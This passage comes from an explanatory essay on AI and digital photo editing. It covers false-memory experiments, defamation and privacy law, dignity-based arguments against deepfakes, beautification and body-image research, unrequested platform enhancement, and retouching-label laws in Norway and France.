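| Edited photos | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Videos of edited photos | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Edited photos produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as the originals did, and videos of edited photos produced about twice as many. But people who saw no edits still misremembered more than two details, so editing the still photos added only 1.5 false memories for every 12 edited pictures, or one for every eight. People who saw videos of edited photos were also more confident in their false memories, by a factor of 1.19. Edits to people produced more false memories than edits to objects or scenery. In the group that saw videos of edited photos, 45% of the answers about people were wrong.

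The participants had seen the originals only minutes earlier, so seeing an original beforehand protects people less than it might seem. Someone who saw Noem's photo of Levy Armstrong's arrest and then the White House's version a few hours later might not remember by evening which expression was real. Seeing the two side by side, as readers of the fact checks did, should help much more.

The experiment doesn't show whether the false memories lasted, because the test came immediately after the second set. Some participants may have remembered both versions and mixed up which came first, which is a milder error than believing a falsehood about someone. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also deliberately avoided edits that could damage anyone's reputation. That was the ethical choice, but it means the experiment didn't test the kind of edit most likely to cause misrepresentation harm.

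The second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image", and the false memories still formed. But every group saw the label, including the one shown unedited images, so we can't tell how many more false memories would have formed without it. "Enhanced" is also vague and could mean only sharper colours.

In *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* (2018), the psychologist Robert Nash compared doctored photos with and without a warning. He asked people about the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London after showing them a genuine photo, a doctored photo with protesters and unrest added, or the doctored photo with a written disclaimer. In two further experiments, about the 2011 royal wedding, he replaced the disclaimer with deliberately clumsy editing. The doctored photos slightly changed some of people's beliefs about the events, and the effects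 were similar in size when a disclaimer or clumsy editing showed that the photo was fake. Nash suggested that a picture can make an event easier to imagine, or make it feel familiar, even if the viewer knows the picture is fake.

Both studies found modest effects, and Nash's photos showed crowds rather than one identifiable person's face. Older work found larger effects, but under much more pressure. In one experiment cited by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, half the participants developed a full or partial false memory after seeing a faked photo from their own childhood over three interviews that included guided imagery exercises. The best guess is that a single altered portrait in a social media feed misleads most people who have no reason to doubt it, shifts the memory of some who have seen the original, and leaves a slight impression even on some who know it is fake. Experiments on darkened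 faces test more directly how viewers judge the person shown.

### Defamation and false light

Kushner called the White House picture "outrageous defamation". In American law, a person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to others, that the statement was of a kind that damages a reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. A photo can count as a statement of fact if a reasonable viewer would take it as one.

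The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. McGraw Hill's *Defamation (of Public Officials)* (2026) traces how the Supreme Court came to require public officials and public figures to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), private individuals have been able to prove less fault, with each state setting its own standard within limits. People become public figures mainly by voluntarily taking a role in public affairs, so a court might well treat Levy Armstrong as one, at least on the subject of the protest. Marta, who only wanted a staff photo, would almost certainly count as a private individual.

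Even actual malice may not be hard to prove for a deliberate edit, because someone who adds tears to a dry face knows they are false. But in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about altered quotations, the Supreme Court held that knowingly changing a person's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if it materially changes their meaning. Applied to photos, that rule would cover even a small deliberate edit if it materially changed the photo's meaning.

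Defamation claims over mild edits more often fail because the plaintiff can't show damage to reputation. Crying during an arrest isn't disgraceful, so Levy Armstrong would have to argue that the tears implied something worse, such as guilt or a collapse of her principles, or rely on the accusation printed over the picture. The Mamdani edit raises a similar problem. To find the edited beard defamatory, a court would have to accept that looking more devoutly Muslim lowers a man in the eyes of decent people, which would lend some respectability to the prejudice the edit exploited.

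Jokes have strong legal protection. Courts don't treat a parody as defamation if no reasonable person would take it as fact, so it can help a defendant to call an altered image a meme. But Rice (2026) explains in *What legal questions are raised when someone shares an altered image?* that free speech protection becomes less straightforward when the fake is hard to spot. A caption or accompanying article can also defeat a claim. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), Britain's highest court rejected a claim by two actors whose faces a newspaper had reproduced on other people's bodies, because anyone who read the article would have learned that the pictures were fakes. The judges knew that some readers would look only at the headline and photos, but they based their decision on what an ordinary reader of the whole article would understand. Nash's results suggest that even careful readers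 may still be influenced by the picture.

False light, a privacy claim available in many American states, looks like a better fit. It covers publicity that portrays someone falsely in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive, if the publisher knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it. The portrayal doesn't have to damage the subject's reputation. A jury could see no shame in crying and still find it highly offensive for a government to fake a prisoner's tears.

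Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to recognise false light in 1998, partly because it overlapped with defamation and could restrict free speech. New York's courts don't recognise it either, so both Levy Armstrong and Mamdani would have had difficulty suing on that basis. Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* raises the further problem of whom to sue. Congress has allowed people to sue the federal government for many kinds of wrong, but the government is still immune from claims of libel and slander. If someone sues an official over something done as part of the job, the government can usually take the official's place as defendant and claim that immunity.

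Marta would struggle for simpler reasons. Nobody thinks less of her because the recruitment poster makes her look rested, so she has no defamation claim, and few juries would find removing dark circles highly offensive. The retouched portrait in her dispute with the hospital does more damage because it implies that she is lying about her health. But lawyers generally can't be sued for defamation over what they present in court. She would do better to challenge the portrait as evidence and ask the hospital for the original file.

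## Can an edit wrong its subject if nobody is deceived?

Defamation and false light both depend on a falsehood that viewers might believe, but an edit can upset its subject without one. Suppose Dan, who works on Marta's ward, takes her staff photo and tells an AI editor to droop her eyelids, flush her cheeks and slacken her mouth so that she looks drunk. He posts the result in the ward's group chat with the caption "AI edit, obviously". Her colleagues know she was sober, and they laugh. Marta is furious, and being told that the picture fooled nobody doesn't help.

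The argument that Dan has wronged her goes like this:

1. People have a claim over how others depict them, at least when the depiction is realistic.
2. Some edits override that claim, or use the subject's face to express contempt for her.
3. Doing either of these things wrongs her, whatever the audience believes.
4. So these edits wrong her even if they carry a label or stay private.

Overriding someone's claim over how they are depicted is a different wrong from expressing contempt for them. The recruitment office overrode Marta's claim when it smoothed her skin without asking, but it meant no contempt. A savage cartoon might express contempt without overriding any claim over realistic pictures. Dan's edit does both. It is easy to see that contempt can be wrong without deception, since Dan could also wrong Marta by sneering at her in the corridor, which gives nobody a false belief. Whether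 people have a claim over how they are depicted is more controversial.

### A right to represent yourself

The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) defends a version of the first premise in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. She writes about realistic AI-made video and audio of people doing or saying things they didn't, and judges it by whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A fake that deceives nobody can therefore still be wrong, and she considers the subject's objection the most distinctive factor.

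De Ruiter starts from Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means to our own ends. Someone who makes Marta's likeness do what she would refuse to do disregards her will. But Dan would also disregard her will by borrowing her bicycle without asking, and de Ruiter accepts that Kant's principle doesn't explain what is special about a face. She therefore adds Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people are their bodies rather than owners of them. Others know us largely through our faces and voices, so anyone who manipulates these interferes with how we acquire a social identity. As evidence, she cites interviews with women who had found their faces in fake pornographic videos, one of whom desperately wanted to say, "That's not me!"

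De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to "digital self-representation", meaning that others may not manipulate data representing their face or voice to show them, very realistically, in ways they would object to. She adds that this right doesn't give people full control over how others represent them.

That wording doesn't exempt small edits, and it clearly covers Dan's. But the reasons for the right get weaker as edits get milder. Few people would feel that a portrait with slightly tidier hair wasn't them. Marta might well feel that about a portrait without the bump on her nose that she shares with her late father, and an editor couldn't know this without asking. Taken literally, the right would also let her veto a brighter version of a group photo. De Ruiter leaves its exact scope to later work. On one sensible reading, an objection has more weight if the edit changes something that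 the subject or the people around her identify her by.

*Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) argues that de Ruiter's account still relies too much on an audience, because a file that never leaves its maker's computer can't affect anyone's social identity. The paper compares making a deepfake to trespassing. A stranger who walks through your garden while you are out wrongs you even if they damage nothing, because you decide who may enter. Kirkpatrick argues that people have a similar interest in deciding who may use their faces to generate new pictures.

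He also imagines that A owes B £50, and that B forges A's signature on a cheque for that amount. The amount is correct, but B has still wronged A by taking a decision that was A's to make. By the same reasoning, adding a smile to Marta's photo could wrong her even if she did smile a second later. Labelling the photo as edited wouldn't help, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

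Kirkpatrick's theory fits photo editing awkwardly. He permits painting and drawing because the artist interprets the subject through their own skill, whereas AI uses the subject's facial data as raw material. But instruction-guided editors typically redraw Marta's face even when only repainting the wall behind her. If using her facial data is what wrongs her, then repainting the wall wrongs her, while a retoucher who slackens her mouth by hand may not, which seems backwards. His other idea, that people should author any actions attributed to them, works better. It covers a false smile or a drunken stare, though it doesn't obviously cover smoother skin, which isn't an action.

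### Edits that force the subject to respond

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe "illocutionary harm", in which someone illegitimately forces a person to say something they would rather not say. This harm doesn't depend on any general right over one's image. They illustrate it with a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. An aide objects that nobody will believe it. Johnson knows that, but he wants to make the man deny it. Even if everyone accepts the denial, the opponent has still had to discuss the rumour in public.

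A fake can wrong its subject even when its content is true. In 2001, a tabloid published genuine photos of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi was determined never to deny the relationship but wasn't ready to discuss it, and she avoided the subject with reporters for several years. Rini and Cohen imagine a fake video in which she announces that she is a lesbian. She would have had to confirm or deny the claim, and she wanted to do neither.

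A very small photo edit can have the same effect. Suppose Marta is ten weeks pregnant and has told nobody at work. Dan gives her a slight bump in the ward's group photo as a joke, and everyone knows he did it. Someone laughs and asks if she has any news. She now has to lie, dodge the question or announce her pregnancy. The pressure comes from the subject matter and the number of people asking, so this argument applies to mild edits more easily than de Ruiter's does. It doesn't apply to slightly smoother skin, which nobody will ask Marta to explain, or to a picture that nobody else sees.

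Rini and Cohen's most speculative worry, which they call panoptic gaslighting, is the closest to low-salience editing. They imagine a campaign of "just slightly changed" videos on social media, each a little different from what the victim remembers, until she stops trusting her memory. Someone who shared a photo library with Marta could attempt this with still pictures. There is some evidence that fakes can work this way. In one experiment they cite, people who saw doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. This harm does involve deception, but the person deceived is the subject, so checking whether an edit misleads the public would miss it.

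### The Italian right to personal identity

Since 1974, Italian judges have recognised a right not to be presented as someone you are not. *L'identità personale* (Pino, 2005) defines it as a person's interest in not having others publicly distort their intellectual, political, social, religious or professional character by attributing to them ideas, opinions or behaviour that aren't theirs.

In the 1974 case, two young people had posed in country dress for a farmers' association's booklet. Campaigners against divorce later used the photo in a referendum campaign, presumably to suggest traditional values, but the two supported divorce and weren't married to each other. The right reached Italy's highest civil court in 1985, in a case where a cigarette company had reused real remarks by the cancer specialist Umberto Veronesi in a way that made him seem to favour light cigarettes.

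Neither case required an insult. Pino stresses that the opinions attributed to a person can be respectable, as long as the person doesn't hold them. A right of this kind would suit Zohran Mamdani better than defamation law, because he could complain that the longer beard misrepresented his religious identity without having to claim that a longer beard is disgraceful.

In *Sentenza 13/1994* (1994), Italy's constitutional court (Corte costituzionale) let a young man keep his surname after officials corrected his birth record. It described personal identity as a "right to be oneself", whatever one's merits or faults. Pino warns that such a phrase could be read to cover almost anything. The more precise 1985 judgment protects a person's identity as others know it, or could discover it with ordinary care, so a private self-image isn't enough. It also separates identity from physical appearance,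 which falls under a different right.

The right to personal identity would probably apply if a Catholic hospital added a crucifix to an atheist nurse's portrait, but probably not if it narrowed her nose. Because the right concerns how a person appears to others, it gives little protection against an edit that everyone recognises as an edit or that nobody sees. It supports the idea that people have a claim over how others present them, but not that this claim still holds when the edit is clearly labelled.

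Pino would base the right on freedom of expression, since attributing an opinion to someone violates their freedom not to express it. This is close to Rini and Cohen's complaint about forced speech, and it means that free expression supports the subject's case as well as the editor's.

### Caricature and criticism

Political cartoonists exaggerate noses, chins and stomachs without asking, and many of their subjects object. A claim over one's depiction would be a bad one if it ruled out such cartoons. De Ruiter avoids this problem by limiting the right she defends to very realistic material, and Kirkpatrick avoids it by treating drawings as the artist's interpretation.

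A critic could ask why realism matters if deception doesn't, and suspect that people dislike realistic edits only because such edits might fool someone. In that case, the dignity argument is really about misrepresentation. There are two decent replies. First, a cartoon is visibly the cartoonist's opinion, whereas a realistic edit uses the subject's own face to express the editor's opinion, and the subject may find it much harder to see that face as someone else's work. Second, a disclaimer may not fully cancel a realistic fake's influence, as Robert Nash's experiments suggested. But the second reply concedes part of the critic's point, because it appeals to a remaining effect on the audience.

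In 2000, the German business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* published a satirical picture, part cartoon and part photograph, of Deutsche Telekom's chief sitting on a crumbling letter T, the company's symbol. DW's *German Court Limits Photo Manipulation* (2005) identifies him as Ron Sommer. The magazine had put his head on another man's body and stretched the head by about 5%. Sommer complained that this made his face longer and paler and his chin fleshier. Germany's Federal Court of Justice sided with the magazine. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that a satirical picture should be judged as a whole and that Sommer should tolerate it.

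Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, or BVerfG (2005), overturned that decision. Readers could see that nobody had really sat on a giant T, but they weren't told that the face had been altered. The judges held that people have a right not to have others distort what looks like a photograph of them and show it around without their consent, even if the editor meant well or the change is flattering. They also held that people have no right to be seen only as they would like to be seen.

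The BVerfG sent the case back, partly because the lower court hadn't asked whether the changes were too trivial to matter. The BVerfG suggested that the changes might be trivial if only a very attentive reader with the original photo could spot them. That is a poor test, since an edit as hard to detect as the tears added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's photo can still matter a great deal.

The ruling mostly protects people from false information about their appearance, so it gives only limited support to the dignity argument. If readers could see that a face was distorted, the image would count as ordinary caricature. But the judges also said that courts must check whether the form of a satire expresses contempt for a person, so the subject might have a complaint even when nobody is misled.

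Suppose a satirical website posts a realistic picture of a minister asleep during a budget debate, clearly labelled as parody. The minister objects, so by de Ruiter's main criterion the edit wrongs him. The best reply is that a person's claim over how they are depicted can be outweighed. The public has a strong interest in mocking people who hold power over it, and a joke about a minister's attention to the budget serves that interest. A joke about his birthmark hardly does. Dan can't appeal to that interest at all, because Marta holds no office and her face at work isn't a public issue.

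Defenders of the claim can rightly add that it leaves critics free to use words, drawings and genuine unflattering photos, but officials could still abuse it. In 2018, a California appeals court rejected a claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over her portrayal in a television drama. As quoted in The IPKat's *Italian court confirms that unauthorized use of Audrey Hepburn's likeness infringes* (2019), the judges refused to let celebrities control their image by "censoring disagreeable portrayals". Pino describes the sort of overreach they feared in a 1987 Italian case. A Rome court held that an unsuccessful candidate for a professorship was entitled to damages because the hiring committee's remarks about his age and publications had harmed his professional image. An appeal court later ruled that the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction. A claim limited to realistic pictures would not have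 covered the committee's remarks, which is a good reason for the limit.

### Private jokes and private files

De Ruiter mentions a man who made a deepfake of his wife appearing on a famous late-night show. His wife obviously knew that she hadn't been on it. De Ruiter accepts a deepfake without the subject's explicit permission if its maker has no reason to expect her to disapprove, discloses that it is fake and means no harm. A friend who puts a silly moustache on Marta for her birthday card would meet these conditions. If the picture unexpectedly upset her, he would deserve little blame, but he ought to delete it.

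Suppose Dan had kept the drunken portrait on his phone and never posted it. De Ruiter says that a fake pornographic video would wrong the person it shows even if only she ever saw it. Kirkpatrick goes further and considers one that nobody but its maker can ever discover. He accepts that people may imagine what they like, even while looking at a photo, but argues that a finished file uses the subject in a way that a thought does not. Still, he acknowledges "a genuine intuition stalemate" with readers who see no wrong in a completely private fake.

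Pornographic fakes support Kirkpatrick's view most strongly, and a photo kept on a phone and edited to make someone look drunk supports it much less. The dignity argument is convincing for the labelled picture in the group chat, where Marta has to face her colleagues' laughter. For a mild edit that nobody will ever see, the argument relies on little more than the comparison with trespass, though Dan can't guarantee that nobody will ever look through his phone.

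### Altered portraits of the dead

Imagine a stranger takes a portrait of Marta's father from his obituary, straightens his nose, gives him a broad grin and posts the result to show off an editing tool. Her father can't object, feel humiliated or answer questions about it.

De Ruiter thinks the stranger should ask the next of kin, who are best placed to know what the dead person would have wanted and to protect his reputation. She notes that relatives sometimes disagree, particularly when a lot of money is at stake. Italian law also looks first to the spouse and children. Some people leave instructions, as the actor Robin Williams did in his will, which prohibits commercial use of his image until 25 years after his death. Salvador Dalí had no surviving relatives, so the Dalí Foundation authorised the AI version of him that greets visitors at a museum in Florida.

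Relatives can give permission on the dead man's behalf or for themselves. When they speak for him, their answer is only as good as their knowledge of him and their goodwill toward him, so a son who hated him couldn't make a demeaning edit respectful by approving it. But an edit also affects the relatives themselves. Marta inherited her father's nose, and she will have to explain to cousins that he never grinned like that. A stranger who repairs a scratch across the print has much less to justify, because he is trying to recover what the camera recorded.

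### What the subject has agreed to

Posting a photo online lets people look at it and perhaps discuss it. Kirkpatrick argues that it doesn't give them blanket permission for other uses, which seems right even if one rejects his larger theory. The hospital put Marta's portrait on its website so that patients could recognise her, and Dan can't tell from that whether she would mind being edited to look drunk.

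A model release, a written agreement that lets a photographer or client use someone's picture, is better evidence of consent, but only for the uses it covers. The two people in the farmers' booklet had willingly posed for the photo, which nobody edited, but they had not agreed to its use in a campaign against divorce. Permission may also be temporary. Ercoli (2016), in *Italian Supreme Court rules on use of a person's image in advertising*, reports on a woman who sued the coffee company Segafredo over its use of her photos. In Italy, an advertiser needs authorisation from the person shown, who can withdraw it.

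Many photo releases include a general permission to alter the picture. Someone who signs one probably expects cropping and colour correction, and perhaps the removal of a stray hair. The permission doesn't plausibly cover a reshaped nose. The signature is also weaker evidence of consent if refusing would have been awkward, as it might be for a nurse whose employer hands her the form.

Asking for one edit isn't consent to another. If Marta asks an AI editor to repaint the wall in her photo and it also slims her face, she hasn't agreed to the slimmer face. She may be happy to keep it once she notices, but she can't accept a change she hasn't seen. An app that showed her the two versions side by side would let her choose.

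When the subject understands and accepts an edit, her own complaint largely disappears. Marta might find Dan's picture hilarious and make it her profile photo, in which case he hasn't overridden her wishes. But a subject can't consent on behalf of other people whom the edit harms. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign team secretly orders a fake recording of him insulting a minority. He has agreed to it, and everyone can tell that it is fake, so he can deny responsibility while it stirs up hatred against the minority, which he hopes will win him votes.

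Consenting to an edit of your own photo doesn't make it acceptable to deceive others with it. Marta can agree to deeper circles under her own eyes, but the people assessing her complaint about the rota never agreed to judge it on a false picture, so she would have to tell them about the edit. If the face were someone else's, telling them would not be enough, because the person pictured could still object to the edit even if nobody was deceived.

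## When does beautification become harmful?

Beautification means editing a photo to make someone more attractive, for example by smoothing skin or slimming a face. If an adult smooths her own skin in a portrait for her living-room wall, the edit is harmless because she chose it and nobody will rely on the result. She could have got much the same picture with make-up and good lighting. The same edit can become harmful if she uses the picture to win something, if someone else makes the change, or if the picture ends up in an advertisement or a passport.

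### What a prettier face suggests

Suppose Marta attaches the picture to an application for a nursing job. The picture directly misrepresents only her skin, which has no bearing on nursing. But people also tend to credit good-looking people with other virtues, such as intelligence or honesty, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect.

In *What is beautiful is still good* (2024), Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues compared ratings of the same faces before and after retouching. They used photos of 462 people with neutral expressions from two research collections and ran each one through the beauty filter of a selfie app with over 500 million downloads. The filter altered the skin and reshaped the eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. The researchers recruited 2,748 adults online, mostly white and living in Britain or the United States, who each rated ten faces on scales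 from 1 to 7. Five of the ten faces were filtered, but the raters didn't know that, and nobody saw both versions of the same person.

After filtering, the average attractiveness rating rose from 3.57 to 5.01, with increases for 96% of the faces and decreases for none. Ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness rose too, although the filter changed only people's appearance. The averages below come from straight lines that Gulati and colleagues fitted to the ratings. For intelligence before filtering, the line is 3.18 + 0.30 × attractiveness, which gives 4.25 at the average attractiveness of 3.57. The slope (here 0.30) is the increase in the trait rating associated with each extra point of attractiveness.

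| Trait | Average before | Average after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.25 | 4.71 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.05 | 4.35 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Sociability | 3.95 | 4.68 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Happiness | 3.47 | 4.22 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The filter raised intelligence ratings by nearly half a point and trustworthiness ratings by about a third of a point. These gains are modest, and they would probably shrink if the raters had also read a CV or had a conversation with the person.

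The filter increased attractiveness most for plainer faces. For the 79 faces that had already scored 5 or more, it made no significant difference to perceived intelligence or trustworthiness. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could even reduce the bias, because they make people look more alike and weaken the link between looks and perceived intelligence. That would work only if everyone used one. If half the applicants for a job filter their photos, those who don't are at a disadvantage.

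Women may also benefit less from filters than men. Filters raised the perceived intelligence of both sexes, but slightly more for men, which widened the gap between them. Gulati and colleagues also write that male raters found women less intelligent after filtering than before. That claim is less certain because it compares ratings across two separately fitted scales, a kind of comparison they call inappropriate elsewhere in the paper.

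In hiring, Marta's edit harms the employer and the other applicants. Earlier research cited by Gulati and colleagues found that attractive people seem better qualified and are more likely to get promotions and higher pay. Marta could reply, with some justification, that employers shouldn't judge nurses by their looks, so the filter only removes an unfair handicap. But leaving photos off applications would do the same without misleading anyone.

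Dating photos are different because viewers have a legitimate interest in what the person looks like. CBS News' *In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI* quotes a dating app user who said of his AI-enhanced photos, "It's very subtle." A subtle change is less likely to cause disappointment on a first date but harder for a match to allow for. If the only result is a wasted evening, the harm is small. The gain in perceived trustworthiness is more worrying, because people use these photos to decide whether to meet a stranger.

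Voters, too, tend to think better of attractive candidates, though the experiment didn't test voting. A smoother portrait won't much change how people see a party leader they have watched on television for years, but a council candidate they know only from a leaflet has more to gain from one.

### When someone else makes the choice

Suppose Marta's brother slims only her in a family wedding photo before sending it round. He may mean it kindly, but she could fairly conclude that he thinks she is too heavy for the picture. The German judges in the Telekom case had this sort of edit in mind when they counted flattering changes among the distortions people needn't accept.

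Children rarely have a say in such edits. A photographer who offers to retouch a school portrait usually deals with the parents, but the child grows up with the picture. Removing jam from a seven-year-old's chin doesn't alter her face, but straightening her teeth replaces the face she had that year with one her parents preferred, and she may be old enough to notice and be hurt by it. Parents could reasonably remove anything that would wash off and ask her about other changes. A bruise needs more care, because it may be evidence that someone hurt her.

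### Enhancement that nobody requested

Some products now alter faces when no one has asked for it. By June 2025, creators had begun to notice odd changes in some of their YouTube Shorts (short vertical videos). The music YouTuber Rick Beato thought his hair looked strange and that he seemed to be wearing make-up, according to RouteNote's *YouTube has been quietly editing creators’ videos with AI*. Other creators described smoothed areas, exaggerated creases in clothing and distorted ears. PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent* reports that creators received no notice and could not opt out. It quotes another music YouTuber, Rhett Shull, who complained that the processing made his work look AI-generated and "deeply misrepresents me and what I do".

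Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, replied for the company. Net Influencer quotes him describing "an experiment on select YouTube Shorts" that used "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise. YouTube compared this to the processing inside phone cameras. On 26 August, Ritchie announced that the company was working on an opt-out.

The comparison with phones is weak, as TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* points out. Phone owners see the processed picture before deciding what to do with it, whereas these creators had already approved a different version. YouTube's better defence is that it routinely rescales and compresses videos after upload, as Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* notes. YouTube may not have meant to beautify Beato either,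 since software that removes grain from a video can easily remove skin texture too. But viewers expect compression to make a video blurrier, not to make a man look as if he is wearing make-up. YouTube was probably within its legal rights, according to a University of Sydney commentary, but that doesn't settle whether it should have asked the creators first.

Complaints had spread to other platforms by August 2026. Foley (2026) reports in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon* that users objected to photos being generated or edited without their consent. An unrequested improvement is particularly awkward on a dating app like Tinder, because a disappointed match will blame the person in the photo for a change she never chose.

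AI image editors can beautify a face while making an unrelated edit. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes how the AI also changed her face. She laughed it off at first, but then started to see herself differently. This is one person's experience, but it fits with the identity drift seen in two studies: Taesiri and colleagues found drift towards smoother faces, and Seo and colleagues found drift towards lighter skin.

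### Edited photos and body image

Smith's unease raises the question of whether pictures like these make people less happy with their own looks. Surveys can't settle this, because if frequent users of beauty filters report more anxiety, the filters may have made them anxious, or anxious people may use filters more. Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning which pictures people see.

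*Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes* reports two such experiments with women. In the first, 90 women aged 18 to 25 spent 15 minutes on a memory task that used photos of other women. One group saw women of normal weight, one saw the same women altered to look underweight, and one saw them altered to look overweight. The second experiment repeated this with 96 women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies. In both, women who saw the normal or overweight bodies were more satisfied with their own size than those who saw the underweight ones. The only measure of behaviour was how much chocolate the women ate afterwards, and it did not differ between the groups. Neither experiment had a group that saw no bodies, so it's unclear whether the thin pictures lowered satisfaction or the others raised it.

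Kleemans, Daalmans and colleagues (2018) tested something closer to everyday retouching in *Picture Perfect*, showing 144 girls aged 14 to 18 either original or retouched Instagram selfies. The girls who saw the retouched selfies felt worse about their bodies, especially if they tended to compare themselves with others. They often spotted the filters but mostly missed the reshaped bodies, and both groups thought the photos looked realistic.

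The average effect is fairly small. Grabe, Ward and Hyde (2008) pooled 77 experiments and surveys on idealised media images and found that body dissatisfaction differed by 0.28 standard deviations between women with more and less exposure. At that size, about 61% of women with less exposure would be more satisfied with their bodies than the average woman with more. An effect this small wouldn't justify calling one smoothed selfie dangerous. It matters more for an advertisement that millions of people see, or for a teenager who scrolls through hundreds of such pictures a day, although a 15-minute experiment can't show how the effects add up.

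Knowing that pictures are retouched offers limited protection. *Altered Images*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which more than half the participants failed to notice that a photo had been airbrushed, even when asked whether it was. People who believed that retouching was common were no better at spotting it. School programmes that taught pupils about manipulated images had only small benefits, which didn't always last. Norwegian research reported in forskning.no's *Unge gjennomskuer sosiale medier. Likevel blir de påvirket* (2026) similarly found that many young people know that algorithms choose what they see but are still influenced by body ideals.

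### Retouched advertising in Norway and France

Governments can require advertisers to disclose retouching that viewers can't spot. Since July 2022, Norway has required a standard label on retouched advertising that changes a person's body shape, size or skin. The Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces the rule, counts the face as part of the body in its guideline. Narrowing a jaw or making lips fuller therefore requires the label, as does removing a single pimple. Unflattering changes count too, so adding a scar requires the label just as removing one does. The label covers about 7% of the picture. If the regulator suspects retouching, the advertiser has to prove that there was none, so the guideline recommends keeping the original files.

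The exemptions follow from the rule's purpose of reducing pressure over body image. Advertisers may whiten teeth or change hair colour without a label, because the only colour changes the rule covers are to skin. They usually don't need a label for brightening the whole picture or removing crumbs from someone's face, and they don't need one for an obvious joke. The rule also doesn't cover make-up, lighting or cosmetic treatment before the photo, so advertisers need a label if they retouch a model's spots but not if make-up hides them.

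Since October 2017, France has required commercial photos of models to carry the words "photographie retouchée" if software has made the model's figure thinner or thicker. According to CMS's *La mention « photographie retouchée » obligatoire à partir du 1er octobre 2017*, the rule aims to help prevent eating disorders, and television is not among the media it covers. The fine is €37,500, or up to 30% of what the advertiser spent on the advertisement.

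The second rule applies to influencers, people paid to promote things to their followers online. It covers altered faces as well as figures and requires a separate label, "virtual images", for AI-generated faces or figures. Offenders face up to a year in prison and a €4,500 fine. The original version, Journal officiel's *LOI no 2023-451 du 9 juin 2023* (2023), required the label to stay visible throughout. The government relaxed the rule in the Official Journal of the French Republic's *Order No 2024-978 of 6 November 2024* (2024), which lets influencers use equivalent wording and exempts those established elsewhere in the European Economic Area.

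| Change to the picture | Norway, advertising | France, photos of models | France, influencers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slimmer waist | Label | Label | Label |
| Narrower nose | Label | No label | Label |
| One pimple removed | Label | No label | Probably a label |
| Whiter teeth | No label | No label | Probably a label |
| Make-up before the photo | No label | No label | No label |
| Person made entirely by AI | No label | Probably no label | "Virtual images" |

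These laws protect audiences, and they apply whether or not the subject consented. Marta's retouched recruitment poster probably wouldn't need a label even in Norway, because it advertises jobs and the rule concerns the sale of goods and services. For the same reason, a Norwegian political party can smooth its candidate's face without a label, unless it is selling something or a platform's own disclosure rules apply.

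There isn't much evidence that retouching labels help viewers. In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eye movements of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements with a general warning, a warning that named body parts, or no warning. The women noticed the labels, but the recordings suggested that naming a body part could draw their eyes to that part, which is nearly the opposite of the label's purpose. Earlier studies of whether labels worked had given mixed results. More recently, Meda Mucundorfeanu and Delia Balaban studied how adolescents respond to retouched influencer advertisements. According to a press release on EINPresswire (2026), labels didn't always help adolescents spot the retouching, but merely suspecting it damaged their trust in the brand.

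That loss of trust suggests that a label could also work by discouraging retouching. An advertiser who doesn't want a large "retouched" badge can avoid it by leaving the model unretouched, and the Norwegian regulator lists less retouching among the law's aims. It is hard to tell whether advertisers are retouching less. Seven months after the law took effect, Zubi (2023), in *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, found some brands using the label but no influencers, and wondered whether the influencers had stopped editing or were hiding it. The trade news site Kom24 later reported that the authorities had carried out two inspections in just over three years and penalised nobody. The regulator still thinks the rule deters people. It also told Kom24 that the labelling duty doesn't cover people generated by AI, so an advertiser can now show flawless skin without a badge by using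 an AI-generated person instead of a real model.

### Identity photos

A passport photo has to show Marta's face as it is, because an officer or machine at the border uses it to decide whether she is the person in the picture. Labelling an edited photo would not help, and neither would her consent. Even an edit that her friends would never notice might narrow her nose or remove a mole that an officer would have used to tell her from her cousin. The US State Department tells applicants not to change their photos with software, phone apps, filters or AI, and British guidance also rules out effects and filters.

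A ban on all retouching also makes a more serious fraud harder. In *The Magic Passport*, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) blended photos of two people into one face and found that commercial face-recognition software could match the result to both. An accomplice with a clean record could apply for a passport with such a picture and give the passport to someone wanted by the police. The blend can look like an ordinary, slightly retouched portrait, so an official who accepted light retouching would have trouble telling it from an acceptable photo. Germany has gone further than a ban. Since May 2025, applicants have had to have their photo taken at the passport office or by a photographer who sends the file over a secure connection, so they have no opportunity to edit it.

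People can break the rule by accident where they still supply their own photos. Some phones smooth skin by default in portrait or selfie mode, so Marta could take a picture against a white wall, edit nothing, and still submit a retouched photo.

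## When does changing skin tone misrepresent someone?

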